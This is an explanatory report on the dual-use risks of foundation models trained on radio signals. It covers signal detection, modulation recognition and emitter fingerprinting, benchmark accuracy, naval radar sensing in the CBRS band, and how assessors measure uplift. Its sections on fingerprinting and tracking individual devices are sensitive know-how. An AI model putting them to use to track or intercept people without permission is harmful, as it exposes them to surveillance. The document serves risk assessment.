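# Dual-use risks of foundation models trained on radio signals

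## Radio signals, the models trained on them and what has to be judged

A radio foundation model is a machine-learning model trained on a large and varied collection of radio recordings and then adapted to particular tasks, such as detecting a transmission, identifying the type of signal or telling one transmitter from another. The models are dual-use because spectrum regulators, network operators and device makers need these abilities, and so does anyone who wants to block or listen in on other people's radio links or track their movements. The field is young. *Wireless Foundation Models*, a survey by Pacheco Huachaca, Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), found six such models from 2024, 23 from 2025 and another 20 from the first half of 2026.

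Anyone deciding whether to fund, license, publish or restrict one of these models needs to know something about radio signals, because the form in which a model receives a signal limits what it can learn.

### From the antenna to a picture

An antenna turns a radio wave into a small voltage, and a converter measures that voltage at regular intervals and stores the results. *IQ Sampling*, a chapter of the online textbook PySDR, summarizes this as "Radio waves in, numbers out." The textbook covers software-defined radio, in which a computer program does work that once needed dedicated circuits.

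The converter must take at least two samples per cycle of the highest frequency present, because with fewer, two different waves could produce the same list of numbers. Wi-Fi at 2.4 GHz would need 4.8 billion samples a second, and a converter that fast costs thousands of dollars. Most receivers therefore shift the signal to a lower frequency before sampling it. This removes the carrier, the steady high-frequency wave that carries the information, and leaves only the variations in its strength and timing. Those variations usually fit within a band 100 kHz to 40 MHz wide, which a much cheaper converter can handle.

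The receiver stores the result as I/Q samples, pairs of numbers that give the wave's amplitude (its strength) and phase (how far it is through its cycle) over time. For the pair I = 0.7, Q = −0.4, the amplitude is $\sqrt{0.7^2 + 0.4^2} \approx 0.81$ and the phase is about −30 degrees. A receiver with a sample rate of 2 MHz produces two million pairs every second. Transmitters send data by varying the carrier, and these variations show up directly in the pairs, so I/Q samples are about as close to the raw signal as a model can get.

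A long run of I/Q samples often looks like noise. A spectrogram, which shows signal strength across time and frequency, makes the structure visible. PySDR's *Frequency Domain* explains that software makes one by cutting the recording into short slices, calculating how much of each frequency every slice contains, and stacking the results as rows. At one million samples a second and 1,024 samples a slice, each row covers about a millisecond and divides the band into steps of roughly 1 kHz. Longer slices separate neighbouring frequencies better but show less precisely when something happened.

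The usual spectrogram also discards the phase. Pacheco Huachaca and colleagues think this may be acceptable for recognising a type of signal, but more limiting for demodulation, the recovery of the transmitted bits. An assessor can tentatively infer that a model that accepts only spectrograms is a worse starting point for reading the content of a transmission than one that accepts I/Q samples.

Every recording contains noise as well as signal. The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) compares the power of the two in decibels, a logarithmic scale:

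$$\mathrm{SNR_{dB}} = 10 \log_{10}\left(\frac{P_{\text{signal}}}{P_{\text{noise}}}\right)$$

When a signal arrives with ten times the power of the noise, the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is 10 dB. If the transmitter moves away until signal and noise are equally strong, the SNR falls to 0 dB. At −3 dB, the noise is twice as strong as the signal. PySDR's *Noise and Random Variables* calls detection below 0 dB "usually pretty tough". An accuracy figure for a radio model therefore means little without the SNR at which it was measured.

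### Three questions about a signal

Spectrum sensing detects whether anything is transmitting and, if so, when and on which frequencies. Modulation recognition determines how the transmitter put information onto the wave. Emitter identification, also called radio fingerprinting, uses the small hardware differences that mark each device's transmissions to identify which individual device sent the signal.

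Suppose two phones of the same model each send a burst on the same Wi-Fi channel, one after the other. Spectrum sensing detects both bursts and gives their times and frequencies. If both phones use the same modulation, modulation recognition gives the same result for each. Only emitter identification, if it works, shows that the bursts came from different phones. Recovering what the phones sent is a separate task that requires demodulation and, if the link is encrypted, the key.

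Research on foundation models is spread unevenly over these tasks. Of the 49 models in the survey by Pacheco Huachaca and colleagues, 12 address signal recognition or demodulation, six address spectrum sensing and monitoring, and three address fingerprinting. Far more estimate the radio channel (the way walls, distance and movement alter a signal on its path), and 24 infer position, direction or distance. The categories overlap because most models cover more than one task. Even so, there is much more work on location than on identity, which matters to anyone worried about tracking.

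### What makes a model a foundation model

The older practice was to train one model for each task, using examples that a person or a simulator had labelled with the right answer. A foundation model instead uses a shared encoder $f_\theta$ to turn a recording $x$ into a list of numbers called features, $z = f_\theta(x)$. A small add-on, or head, then turns the features into an answer for task $t$, written $\hat{y}_t = \phi_t(z)$. Researchers can sometimes adapt the model to a new task by training only a new head on a few labelled examples and leaving the encoder unchanged.

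The encoder usually learns by self-supervision, which means its training targets come from the data itself rather than from human labels. In one common version, the developer hides patches of a spectrogram and trains the model to fill them in. The method suits radio because recordings are easy to collect or simulate, while labels are expensive.

Pacheco Huachaca and colleagues set three conditions for calling the result a foundation model:

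1. The developers pretrained it on broad and diverse data, so that it captured general structure and did not simply solve one task.
2. Its features are reusable across tasks, with no separate pretraining for each.
3. Those tasks differ in kind, for instance in the form of the answer, the ability required or the field of application.

Self-supervised pretraining alone does not meet these conditions. A model might learn to fill gaps in recordings from one laboratory and then sort recordings from the same laboratory by modulation. Even if the pretraining is large and the accuracy high, the model may have learned little beyond that laboratory's signals. Adding more tasks helps only if they require the model to learn something different. The survey classes such systems as pretrained specialists and gives more weight to tests under distribution shift, where the data come from a new place, receiver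 or kind of signal. Only three of its 12 signal-recognition models were tested on data that clearly differed from their pretraining data.

This definition is stricter than the common one, and developers who use the term more loosely are not being dishonest. The label matters less for judging harm than one might expect, because a pretrained specialist model that fails all three conditions could still be very good at the one task a malicious user cares about. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft guideline for developers, acknowledges in a footnote that many smaller, domain-specific models are also open to harmful misuse, but leaves them outside its scope.

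Calling a radio model a foundation model changes what an assessor has to review. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), the Stanford report that introduced the term, describes these models as "intermediary assets" that people build on rather than deploy directly. The assessor therefore has to consider the heads that other people might add as well as those the developer supplied.

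### Jamming, interception and tracking

Jamming means deliberately transmitting so that others cannot use a radio signal. A recognition model does not transmit, but it could help a jammer by identifying what is on the air. An engineer tracing interference on an ambulance channel needs the same information, as do radios that share a band and must find a free frequency before transmitting.

Interception means receiving signals meant for others and drawing information from their content or pattern. Pattern matters because encryption may hide a message's content without hiding that someone sent it. A spectrum authority looking for unlicensed transmitters also has to receive and classify signals not addressed to it.

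Tracking means following a device, vehicle or person over time through radio signals. Some targets broadcast their own position. Commercial aircraft do this in a format called ADS-B, the worked example in PySDR's *Link Budgets*, and anyone with a suitable receiver can follow them. Emitter identification attempts the harder task of recognising a transmitter that does not broadcast its identity. A network can use it to check a device's claimed identity, and an observer can use it to establish that the same device was in two places on two different days.

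In all these cases, a lawful user and a harmful one may run the same computation and differ only in their permission and purpose. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar difficulty in cybersecurity. Searching software for flaws is not in itself misuse, so a company that monitors its customers' queries must still sort the legitimate searches from the criminal ones. This sorting is probably harder for radio, because a file of I/Q samples almost never reveals the user's purpose, while a typed request sometimes does.

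### Uplift

Uplift is what a model lets an actor do beyond what the actor could already do by other available means. A model that could perform a step in a harmful activity would not necessarily make that activity easier.

Marginal risk is the additional risk a model poses to society relative to closed models, older technology or another stated reference point. The idea comes from the dispute over open weights, the practice of publishing a trained model's parameters so that anyone can run and adapt it. Kapoor and colleagues proposed judging open models by their marginal risk, pointing out that open language models can give accurate information about dangerous pathogens but that the same information is on the internet. In their scheme, the analyst names the threat and the likely actors, establishes how much risk and defence exist without the model, and only then looks for evidence that the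 model makes things worse. The analyst also considers how easily defenders could respond and states any uncertainties. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against this scheme and found six incomplete.

The argument can count for or against open release, though it is sometimes taken for a defence of it. The paper applies it to two cases. In the paper's assessment, the marginal risk is low for automated searches for software flaws, because attackers had such tools long before and defenders can use the new ones too. The marginal risk is considerable for sexualised images of real people made without their consent, because adapted open models let non-experts produce pictures of a chosen person, and users can easily remove the safeguards.

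As the U.S. AI Safety Institute observes, harm often depends on a series of tasks, only some of which a model helps with, and bad actors may already have tools that suit them better. In radio, those older tools include conventional signal processing and narrow models trained for one task. Radio also has physical requirements that software does not meet.

*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) proposes measuring uplift by dividing the performance of people with AI by the performance of people alone, so that 1.0 means no gain. The result depends heavily on the baseline. In an invented example, an operator correctly names the modulation of 40 signals in 100 by eye and 80 with a new foundation model, which gives a ratio of 2. But if free software already gets that operator to 76, the ratio against the real alternative is 80/76, or about 1.05, and this is the figure that measures uplift as defined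 above. For a classifier that runs unattended, a human baseline may make no sense, and the fair comparison is with other software. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a main label, partly because the word presumes an improvement that the evidence does not always support.

A more serious objection is that the baseline tends to move. If assessors compare each release only with the one before, every step can look harmless while the total increase grows. Ten successive improvements of five per cent, for example, produce a model 63 per cent better than the original. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that small increases in marginal risk add up, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes a "boiling frog" dynamic in which risk rises across a whole field without anyone detecting it. A sensible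 precaution is to compare each model with both the best tools available today and those available at a fixed earlier date.

Kapoor and colleagues also acknowledge that their scheme does not weigh risks against benefits and cannot cover dangers that nobody has thought of. The dispute that prompted the scheme has not ended. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) still says it is unclear how much risk open-weight models add compared with closed ones.

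### The order of the assessment

An assessor can take a radio foundation model through five questions, each of which relies on the answers before it.

1. **What does the model do?** The answer should name the tasks, the kinds of signal, the SNR and the conditions under which the results hold.
2. **What does it add?** Here the comparison is with narrow models and ordinary tools, and a strong result under the first question can shrink to almost nothing.
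3. **For whom?** A military signals unit and a jealous former partner start from very different places. Release can narrow the gap between strong and weak actors while raising the total of dangerous capability, according to *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), which recommends listing each class of actor with its chances of access under restriction and under release. Size matters as well. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, expect misuse of the largest open-weight models to be concentrated among well-resourced actors, because running and adapting those models takes substantial computing power and expertise. Some radio models are small by design, so that they can run on modest devices, and for them that barrier may be low.
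4. **How does anyone test that?** Success on one task is poor evidence of success on another, even a related one, and a realistic rehearsal of the harmful use may itself be dangerous or illegal.
5. **What can anyone control?** The candidates are the model's weights, the data, the radio equipment and the use.

The assessor considers controls last because restricting access to a model's weights achieves little if the main obstacle to a given harm is obtaining a transmitter or a well-placed receiver. Controls still have to be considered before publication because, as Tse and colleagues point out, a developer can release a closed model at any time but can't undo the release.

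## Detecting signals and recognising their modulation

A receiver on an unfamiliar band must detect a transmission before it can classify the signal. Engineers had methods for both steps long before they used neural networks, and small models trained for only one of the steps now outperform many of those methods. The older methods and the small models are the baseline for judging whether a radio foundation model adds a capability.

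### Energy detection

The simplest detector measures how much power arrives in a band and compares it with a threshold. For $N$ I/Q samples $x_1, \dots, x_N$, it computes the average power

$$T = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} |x_n|^2$$

and reports a transmission if $T$ exceeds the threshold $\lambda$. The method requires no knowledge of the signal beyond the band it might occupy, so the same detector works for a phone or a radar.

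Noise carries power too, and its average over a short stretch fluctuates, so the detector will sometimes raise a false alarm in an empty band and sometimes miss a signal that is there. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases missed detections. For a given signal, only more data reduces both errors at once. The right threshold depends on the user. A radio borrowing an ambulance service's channel should above all avoid misses, while an authority that sends out a van after every alarm has reason to worry about false alarms.

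Sohrabi, Viswanathan and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Data-Driven Spectrum Access Technologies for 6G* how much listening for longer helps a receiver detect weak signals. If the receiver knows the noise power exactly, the lowest SNR it can detect falls in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of samples, so a signal ten times weaker takes about a hundred times as long to find. In theory, such a receiver could detect any signal, however weak, if it listened for long enough.

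In practice no receiver knows the noise power exactly, because calibration is imperfect and nearby transmitters come and go. Suppose the true noise power lies somewhere between $\sigma^2/\alpha$ and $\alpha\sigma^2$, for some $\alpha$ above 1. To avoid constant false alarms when the noise is at its loudest, the threshold has to sit at $\alpha\sigma^2$ or higher. When the noise is at its quietest, a signal of power $S$ raises the total only to $\sigma^2/\alpha + S$. The total passes the threshold only if $S > \alpha\sigma^2 - \sigma^2/\alpha$. Dividing by the quiet noise level gives

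$$\mathrm{SNR} > \alpha^2 - 1.$$

Below that value, a weak signal in quiet noise looks the same as an empty band in loud noise, however long the receiver listens. Engineers call this limit the SNR wall. If the noise power is uncertain by 1 dB in either direction, the formula gives a wall of about −2.3 dB. Cutting the uncertainty to 0.1 dB lowers it to about −13.3 dB, so careful calibration may help more than a better algorithm.

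A matched filter avoids the wall by comparing the recording with an exact copy of the expected signal. It needs only about ten times as long to find a signal ten times weaker, and uncertainty about the noise lengthens the search but doesn't make detection impossible. However, someone must know the signal in advance. Sohrabi and colleagues regard the matched filter's performance as an upper bound on what more sophisticated detectors, including learned ones, could achieve. This bound is useful to an assessor because pretraining cannot recover a signal that a receiver with a perfect copy of it would miss.

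### What learned detectors add

Learned detectors fall between these two methods. They have no exact copy of the signal, but training on many examples lets them use its shape as well as its power. Most build on older ideas. *An Efficient Blind Detection of OFDM Signals with Unknown Parameters* (2026) describes the typical system as a neural network added to spectrograms, repeating statistical patterns or correlations between samples, and does not count learned sensing as a separate class. *SpectrumFM* (2025), which presents a foundation model for spectrum management, cites a learned detector that needs no prior measurement of the background noise and is therefore less affected by the SNR wall.

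A spectrogram also lets developers use methods from computer vision. An object detector draws a box around each transmission, and the edges of the box give its start, end and frequency range. Segmentation labels every cell of the spectrogram, which can separate overlapping signals of irregular shape. These methods come closer to listing what was transmitted, whereas an energy detector only reports whether a band chosen in advance contains a signal.

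How much learned methods improve detection depends heavily on what they are compared with. *Self-Adaptive and Robust Federated Spectrum Sensing without Benign Majority for Cellular Networks* (2025) cites an experiment in which energy detection was about 60 per cent accurate and learned methods were nearly perfect.

A better-documented comparison comes from the U.S. National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). *Deep Learning Classification of 3.5 GHz Band Spectrograms* (Lees, Wunderlich and colleagues, 2018) tested 13 ways of detecting one naval air traffic control radar. The researchers had 14,739 one-minute spectrograms, recorded over two months in San Diego and two months in Virginia Beach. One researcher labelled 4,491 of them by eye. The team trained the models on 4,285 single channels, half containing the radar, and tested them on 509 other spectrograms chosen to balance the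 two sites, two antenna types, and the presence or absence of interference from a second radar.

Each method's result is the area under its ROC curve, which equals the chance that the method gives a higher score to a randomly chosen channel with the radar than to one without it. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect detector would give 1. Plain energy detection reached 0.854, and a version that used the regular sweep of the radar's antenna reached 0.884. A convolutional neural network, which slides small learned filters across its input, reached 0.997 with only three layers.

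Large models had no advantage here. A linear support vector machine, a much older kind of classifier, scored 0.991, and its difference from the small network was not statistically significant. Two big networks designed for photographs scored exactly 0.500, so they learned nothing useful from this amount of data.

In one recording, strong emissions from the second radar caused the energy detector to raise a false alarm in every channel, while the small network raised none. In another, weaker emissions from the same radar caused errors by the network in several channels but did not affect the energy detector.

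Lees and colleagues acknowledge most of the comparison's limits. They had no access to ships' positions to check the labels against, so a radar signal too faint for a human to see would have counted as absent. Nearly three quarters of the labelled spectrograms came from recordings that the equipment had kept because a strong signal was present. The spectrograms also lacked phase information, which ruled out applying a matched filter to the original signal. The study therefore shows that learned detectors beat energy detection on low-resolution data, but not whether they beat the best conventional detector on full I/Q samples.

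Balanced test sets also make alarms look more reliable than they are in the field. With the threshold set for a 1 per cent false-alarm rate, the small network detected 97 per cent of the radar signals. If the radar were present in one channel reading in 20, about one alarm in six would be false.

Later systems have had to find radar underneath busy 5G traffic, where performance is measured against the ratio of signal to interference plus noise (SINR). *Pushing the Boundaries in CBRS Band* (2025) reports that an earlier detector, ESC+, exceeded 99 per cent accuracy at an SINR of 17 dB, and that SenseORAN detected every radar at 12 dB and above. Both adapted YOLO, an object detector made for ordinary images. The paper reports no known robust result below 12 dB as of October 2025. By August 2026, a survey of 25 studies, *Radar Detection in the CBRS Band* (Baduwal and Paudel, 2026), cited learned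 detectors that worked in some cases at −5 dB.

### Protecting naval radar in a shared band

The radar studies have a civilian purpose. The United States lets commercial networks use a band around 3.5 GHz, the Citizens Broadband Radio Service, provided they give way to the Navy. Federal users rank first, holders of priority licences second and everyone else third. Coastal sensors listen for radar and alert a central system, which moves commercial transmitters to other frequencies or lowers their power. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) approved the first sensor networks, run by Federated Wireless, CommScope and Google, according to RCR Wireless' *Federated's coastal sensor network is ready to support CBRS roll-outs*.

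According to Baduwal and Paudel's summary of the rules, a sensor must detect a radar within 60 seconds with at least 99 per cent probability. The central system then has 300 seconds to clear the interference, according to slides from NIST. The FCC sets no strict limit on false alarms, so an over-sensitive detector can force commercial users to vacate a channel when no ship is present. Operators can require several sensors to detect a radar before acting, but they may then miss a real one if the sensors are badly synchronised.

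Ordinary signal processing can do this job. Baduwal and Paudel report that matched filters have met the required performance when the radar's signal is known. They see learned detectors as better suited to varied radars and heavy interference, and expect future sensors to use a fast conventional detector to pick out candidates and a neural network to check them. They also warn that most learned systems were developed in controlled conditions and may not work as well in live ones. FCC approval of a sensor network is therefore not evidence that it uses neural networks.

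The scheme also shows that detecting a signal can be sensitive even without identifying it. A coastal sensor that detects a naval radar has in effect detected a warship. The federal rules, reproduced in FindLaw's *Environmental sensing capability*, forbid the network from storing or disclosing information about the movement or position of federal systems. The Department of Defense also restricted the NIST spectrogram library to official use, but cleared the paper describing the detectors for publication. In both cases, officials treated records of when and where a radar was transmitting as more sensitive than the method of detecting it.

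The arrangement is still changing. In September 2026 the FCC (2026) granted Federated Wireless a conditional emergency waiver from the duty to detect and protect federal users, after a similar order in April, during an emergency in Guam. Google is leaving spectrum management in the band, and its customers have until June 2027 to move, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Google Exiting CBRS Spectrum Management*. MITRE (2026), a non-profit research organisation, describes a separate set of sensors built to study how well the sharing works.

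### How a receiver recognises a modulation

Once a detector finds a signal, modulation recognition can begin. Many digital transmitters choose from a fixed set of amplitudes and phases, which appear as a pattern of points when I is plotted against Q. The BPSK format uses two points, QPSK four, 16-QAM 16 and 64-QAM 64. A format with more points carries more bits at a time, but its points sit closer together, so it takes less noise to blur them.

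One older approach is to ask which modulation makes the recording most probable. For a recording $x$ and candidate modulations $m$, the classifier chooses

$$\hat{m} = \arg\max_m \; p(x \mid m).$$

If all candidate modulations are equally common and the assumptions about noise and channel are right, no method makes fewer errors than maximum-likelihood classification. Those assumptions are hard to get right because a receiver that has just found an unknown signal does not know its exact frequency, its timing or the echoes on its path. It has to estimate each of these or average over all the possibilities, which is slow and causes errors when the channel differs from the model.

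The other approach reduces the recording to a few statistics that differ between modulations. For example, the average square of the signal's points distinguishes BPSK from QPSK. BPSK's two points can be written as +1 and −1, which both give 1 when squared, so the average is 1. QPSK's four points can be written as 1, $i$, −1 and $-i$. Their squares alternate between 1 and −1, so the average is zero.

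Distinguishing denser patterns requires averages of higher powers of the signal, and the differences between patterns become smaller. A common fourth-order statistic, called a cumulant, is −2 for ideal BPSK, −1 for QPSK, about −0.68 for 16-QAM and about −0.62 for 64-QAM. A short recording gives only a rough estimate of this statistic, and the error can easily hide the 0.06 difference between 16-QAM and 64-QAM. A conventional classifier, such as a set of decision trees, then uses a dozen or so of these statistics to identify the modulation.

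### O'Shea and the RadioML datasets

In 2016 O'Shea and colleagues trained a shallow convolutional network directly on I/Q samples instead of hand-designed statistics. According to *Deep Meets Classical* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the network beat classifiers based on cumulants, especially at low SNR. In 2018 O'Shea's group extended the work to signals sent over the air, using a deeper network and comparing it with a strong conventional method, decision trees fed with higher-order statistics.

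The datasets have stayed in use longer than the networks. O'Shea and colleagues introduced RadioML 2016.10a with the first paper, and the larger RadioML 2018.01a followed. *Efficient Automatic Modulation Classification for Next-Generation Wireless Networks* (2026) describes their composition as follows.

| | RadioML 2016.10a | RadioML 2018.01a |
|---|---|---|
| Recordings | 220,000 | more than 2.5 million |
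| Modulations | 11 | 24 |
| SNR range | −20 to +18 dB | −20 to +30 dB |
| I/Q samples per recording | 128 | 1,024 |

Researchers still use the 2016 set as a standard test, and top scores are now in the low to mid sixties. Zhou, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Radio-FM*, measured 63.3 per cent for the largest version of their own foundation model and 63.8 per cent for SpectrumFM.

Researchers have made clearer progress in reducing the number of labelled examples a classifier needs. *Modulation Consistency-based Contrastive Learning for Self-Supervised Automatic Modulation Classification* (2026) pretrained a narrow model without labels and then gave it a few labelled examples. The model reached 51.8 per cent with the fewest labels and 61.9 per cent with 50 times as many, so it needed few labels to reach most of its performance.

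Computing power is no obstacle either. Yin and colleagues combined a small network with a feature-based classifier and trained the whole system on one ordinary processor core in under three minutes. The system has about 200,000 parameters and takes up roughly 5 MB. Its overall accuracy was 55.8 per cent, below the best published scores, partly because they trained it on only a tenth of the dataset.

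### What an average of 63 per cent hides

A classifier with a reported accuracy of 63 per cent on RadioML 2016.10a usually does much worse than that on noisy signals and better on clear ones. The dataset has equal numbers of recordings at 20 signal-to-noise ratios, from −20 to +18 dB in steps of 2 dB, and the reported accuracy is usually an average over all of them. Yin and colleagues found that the accuracy of every method they tested approached 9 per cent below about −10 dB, which is roughly what guessing among the 11 modulations would give.

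An invented classifier shows how the average comes about. Suppose it scores 10 per cent at the five levels below −10 dB, an average of 58 per cent at the five levels from −10 to −2 dB, and 92 per cent at the ten levels from 0 dB up. Its overall accuracy is

$$\frac{5 \times 10 + 5 \times 58 + 10 \times 92}{20} = 63 \text{ per cent}.$$

This classifier is nearly useless on very weak signals and dependable on strong ones, so it is right about 63 per cent of the time at hardly any noise level. Averaging across noise levels also limits how high scores can go, because a classifier that made no errors from −10 dB up and guessed below that would average only about 77 per cent.

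Averages can also conceal which method is better. Yin and colleagues split their results by SNR:

| Classifier | All levels | 0 dB and below | 6 dB and above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best feature-based classifier | 50.7% | 24.1% | 84.3% |
| Small neural network | 52.7% | 33.6% | 76.2% |
| The two combined | 55.8% | 33.7% | 83.5% |

The first two rows differ by only two points overall, but the network is well ahead on noisy signals and the older method is well ahead on clean ones, at least with this little training data. Comparing a foundation model only with another neural network would therefore leave out the stronger competitor at high SNR.

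Averaging can also hide errors in confidence scores. Across the whole test set, the confidence of each of the two classifiers differed from its accuracy by less than 2 percentage points on average. The gap was 6 to 8 points within the high-SNR and low-SNR groups, but the errors were in opposite directions and cancelled out in the overall average.

Even at +18 dB, the combined system still made some errors, mostly confusing 16-QAM with 64-QAM and, among the analogue formats, wideband FM with a form of AM. An overall score does not show this, though it would matter a great deal to anyone interested in one of those four formats.

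### Flaws in the data

The makers of RadioML 2016.10a simulated its signals with GNU Radio, a free software toolkit, and added modelled noise, echoes and fading. The digital signals carry text by Shakespeare and the analogue ones carry audio, according to *HFEMCNet* (2026), which presents another compact classifier. The two analogue formats are hard to tell apart during quiet passages in the audio, so some recordings may carry a label that nobody could recover from the 128 samples provided. Zhou and colleagues suspect that uncertainty in the data, rather than model size, may now limit accuracy once a model has all the training examples. DeepSig, the company that distributes the RadioML sets, has warned users of known errors in them and advised researchers to generate their own data or record real signals.

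Scores from different papers are also hard to compare, because researchers use different parts of the data. Yin and colleagues trained on about 22,000 recordings from the 2016 set, while *HFEMCNet* reports 72,000. *Efficient Automatic Modulation Classification for Next-Generation Wireless Networks* used half of the 2018 set because of hardware limits. These choices alone may explain a difference of one or two points between papers.

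Dependence on simulation is a more serious weakness. When training and test recordings come from the same simulator, a classifier can score well by learning that simulator's artefacts. Baduwal and Paudel make the same point about radar, where simulators cannot fully reproduce hardware imperfections and reflections. Simulated data is attractive because it is cheap and every label is known. Recordings of real radars are more convincing, but they are scarce and may be restricted.

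RadioML tests are usually closed-set as well. The classifier must pick one of 11 or 24 known modulations, even for a signal that uses none of them, and receivers in the field will pick up such signals. Some companies say they have dealt with this problem. Military Embedded Systems' *Radio-frequency counter-drone engine detects uncataloged emissions* reports a claim by DroneShield, an Australian firm, that its detector can identify drone signals missing from its catalogue. An assessor would want to know the false-alarm rate before giving this claim much weight.

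### Small changes, large errors

Slight changes to the input can greatly reduce accuracy. Yin and colleagues took classifiers trained on unaltered RadioML recordings and tested them on recordings with ordinary imperfections added. A small mismatch in sampling rate lowered the combined system's accuracy by 8 percentage points, and a simple echo lowered it by 9. A frequency error left over after tuning had the largest effect, lowering accuracy by as much as 24 points, to 32 per cent. The simulated training data already contained some echoes and frequency errors, but including them was not enough to make the classifiers robust.

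The echo lowered the neural network's accuracy by 12 points and the feature-based classifier's by fewer than three, while the largest frequency error reduced both to 31 per cent. A single robustness score would not have shown that the gap between the methods depended on the type of distortion.

None of these changes was designed to fool a classifier. Someone trying to fool one could presumably impair it at least as much, so a safety-critical system should not rely on a modulation classifier alone. This reliability problem affects lawful and harmful users alike.

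Fragility is a poor safeguard, however, because a model that fails on a new receiver may recover after retraining on recordings from that receiver, and small classifiers train in minutes. The initial drop in accuracy matters less to an assessor than how much labelled data the retraining takes and whether a pretrained model needs less.

### What an assessor may infer

Existing tools can already detect strong signals and identify common modulations. Energy detectors need almost no computing power, and a system of a few megabytes can recognise many clean signals. A foundation model that only matches them provides little uplift, however large it is. An improvement at signal-to-noise ratios between about −10 and 0 dB would be more significant, because narrow classifiers have some use in that range but aren't dependable. Reliable results on unfamiliar receivers would also be more significant, as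 would the ability to reject unknown signals without constant false alarms.

An assessor needs the model's accuracy at each SNR and for each modulation, measured on real recordings from equipment not used in training. The comparison should include a well-tuned conventional method as well as other neural networks. For a detector, the assessor also needs the false-alarm rate and an estimate of how often the signal is really present. The assessor should judge detection and modulation recognition separately, because a jammer may benefit from knowing that a channel is in use even if the model cannot identify the modulation.

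Recognising a signal's modulation brings an eavesdropper only slightly closer to the content of a message. The eavesdropper must still demodulate the signal, then decode the error-correcting code and interpret the data format. On many standard links, including Wi-Fi, the transmitter indicates the modulation at the start of each burst, so an ordinary receiver doesn't need a classifier. Recognition is more useful on links whose format is unknown, but the later steps are also harder on those links, and none of them breaks encryption.

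## Identifying individual transmitters

Emitter identification comes closer to singling out one person's device than spectrum sensing or modulation recognition does. Its published accuracy ranges from nearly perfect to no better than guessing, sometimes for the same neural network on different days.

### Why identical devices differ

Manufacturers build radio components to a tolerance, so no two amplifiers or crystals are exactly alike. Cekic, Gopalakrishnan and Madhow (2020), in *Wireless Fingerprinting via Deep Learning*, describe how these variations mark a signal. A transmitter makes its wave from two components, I and Q, which should be equally strong and exactly a quarter of a cycle apart. They are usually slightly off, which distorts the pattern of points at the receiver. The converter that turns numbers into voltages has steps of slightly unequal size. The power amplifier should multiply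 every input by the same factor, but it flattens strong ones. Engineers often approximate its output $y$ for an input $x$ as

$$y = a_1x + a_2x^2 + a_3x^3.$$

A perfect amplifier would have only the first term. In real amplifiers, the coefficients of the other two terms are small and vary slightly from device to device.

The crystal that sets a transmitter's carrier frequency also introduces a small error. The Wi-Fi standard tolerates an error of 20 parts per million, which is 48 kHz at 2.4 GHz, so two devices can differ by an easily measurable amount. But the error shifts by a few parts per million with each degree of temperature, and it changes as the crystal ages. Cekic and colleagues therefore treat it as an unsuitable basis for a lasting fingerprint.

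Early systems measured a few features that engineers had chosen. A convolutional network instead receives I/Q samples labelled with the device that sent them, and training adjusts its filters until it names the right device more often. Nobody specifies which imperfections it should use. Al-Shawabka, Restuccia and colleagues, in *Exposing the Fingerprint*, cut each transmission into short slices, had the network estimate the probability of every device from each slice, and chose the device with the highest total:

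$$\hat{d} = \arg\max_d \sum_{j=1}^{S} P_{d,j}$$

Here $P_{d,j}$ is the probability that slice $j$ came from device $d$. Weak evidence from single slices can add up to a fairly confident identification of the device over a whole transmission.

### From cloned phones to DARPA

Radio fingerprinting was sold commercially long before deep learning. *Controlling Cell Phone Fraud in the US* (Clarke, Kemper and Wyckoff, 2001) describes how criminals in the 1990s captured the identifying numbers that mobile phones broadcast and copied them into other phones to get free service. Fingerprinting could detect a cloned phone because its signal differed from the original's, even though both broadcast the same number. Gregson (1997) reported that cloning would cost the industry an estimated $1 billion that year and that two firms were selling fingerprinting systems to stop it. Corsair had launched PhonePrint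 in 1995, and Cellular Technical Services had launched Blackbird a year later. According to Urgent Communications, an operator in Chicago used such a system to spot clones within a fraction of a second and disconnect their calls.

The fingerprinting technology was originally used for signals intelligence, according to Corsair in RCR Wireless' *Corsair Signs AT&T Deal to Deploy Fraud Network*. It therefore moved from surveillance to fraud prevention, whereas people usually worry that civilian technology will be used for surveillance.

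The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the U.S. military, launched its Radio Frequency Machine Learning Systems programme in August 2017. In DARPA's *The Radio Frequency Spectrum + Machine Learning = A New Wave in Radio Technology* (2017), programme manager Paul Tilghman describes a system that could detect subtle differences between mass-produced devices and distinguish their signals from signals meant to deceive or break into the devices.

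DARPA's RFMLS programme, which has since ended, had four tasks: fingerprinting transmitters, strengthening a transmitter's own fingerprint by adjusting what it sends, picking out important signals in a wide band, and tuning a receiver automatically. The programme's web page, *RFMLS*, gives wireless security as the reason for the fingerprinting work, because attackers can clone a device's software identity. It also lists signals intelligence and electronic warfare among the fields that the programme should improve. One contractor, BAE Systems, received $9.2 million, according to its *DARPA contract to apply machine learning to the radio frequency spectrum*.

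### Ten thousand transmitters

DARPA also supplied the data for the largest published test. Al-Shawabka and colleagues used recordings of 5,117 Wi-Fi devices, with an average of 166 transmissions each, and 5,000 aircraft transmitters, with an average of 76. The aircraft were sending ADS-B messages, which report their position. They trained two convolutional networks, one with 50 layers and one much shallower, on different numbers of transmitters. For Wi-Fi, they also tried the data with and without equalization, which uses a known part of the message to estimate and reverse the channel's effect on the signal. The best accuracy for whole transmissions was as follows.

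| Transmitters of each kind | Wi-Fi | Aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 64% | 92% |
| 250 | 63% | 88% |
| 500 | 61% | 90% |
| 5,000 | 26% | 77% |

Accuracy in identifying Wi-Fi devices hardly changed between 50 and 500 devices, then fell by more than half, to 26 per cent, with 5,000. That is about 1,300 times better than guessing, which would be right 0.02 per cent of the time. A result this accurate could shorten a list of suspects, but it can't prove which device sent a message.

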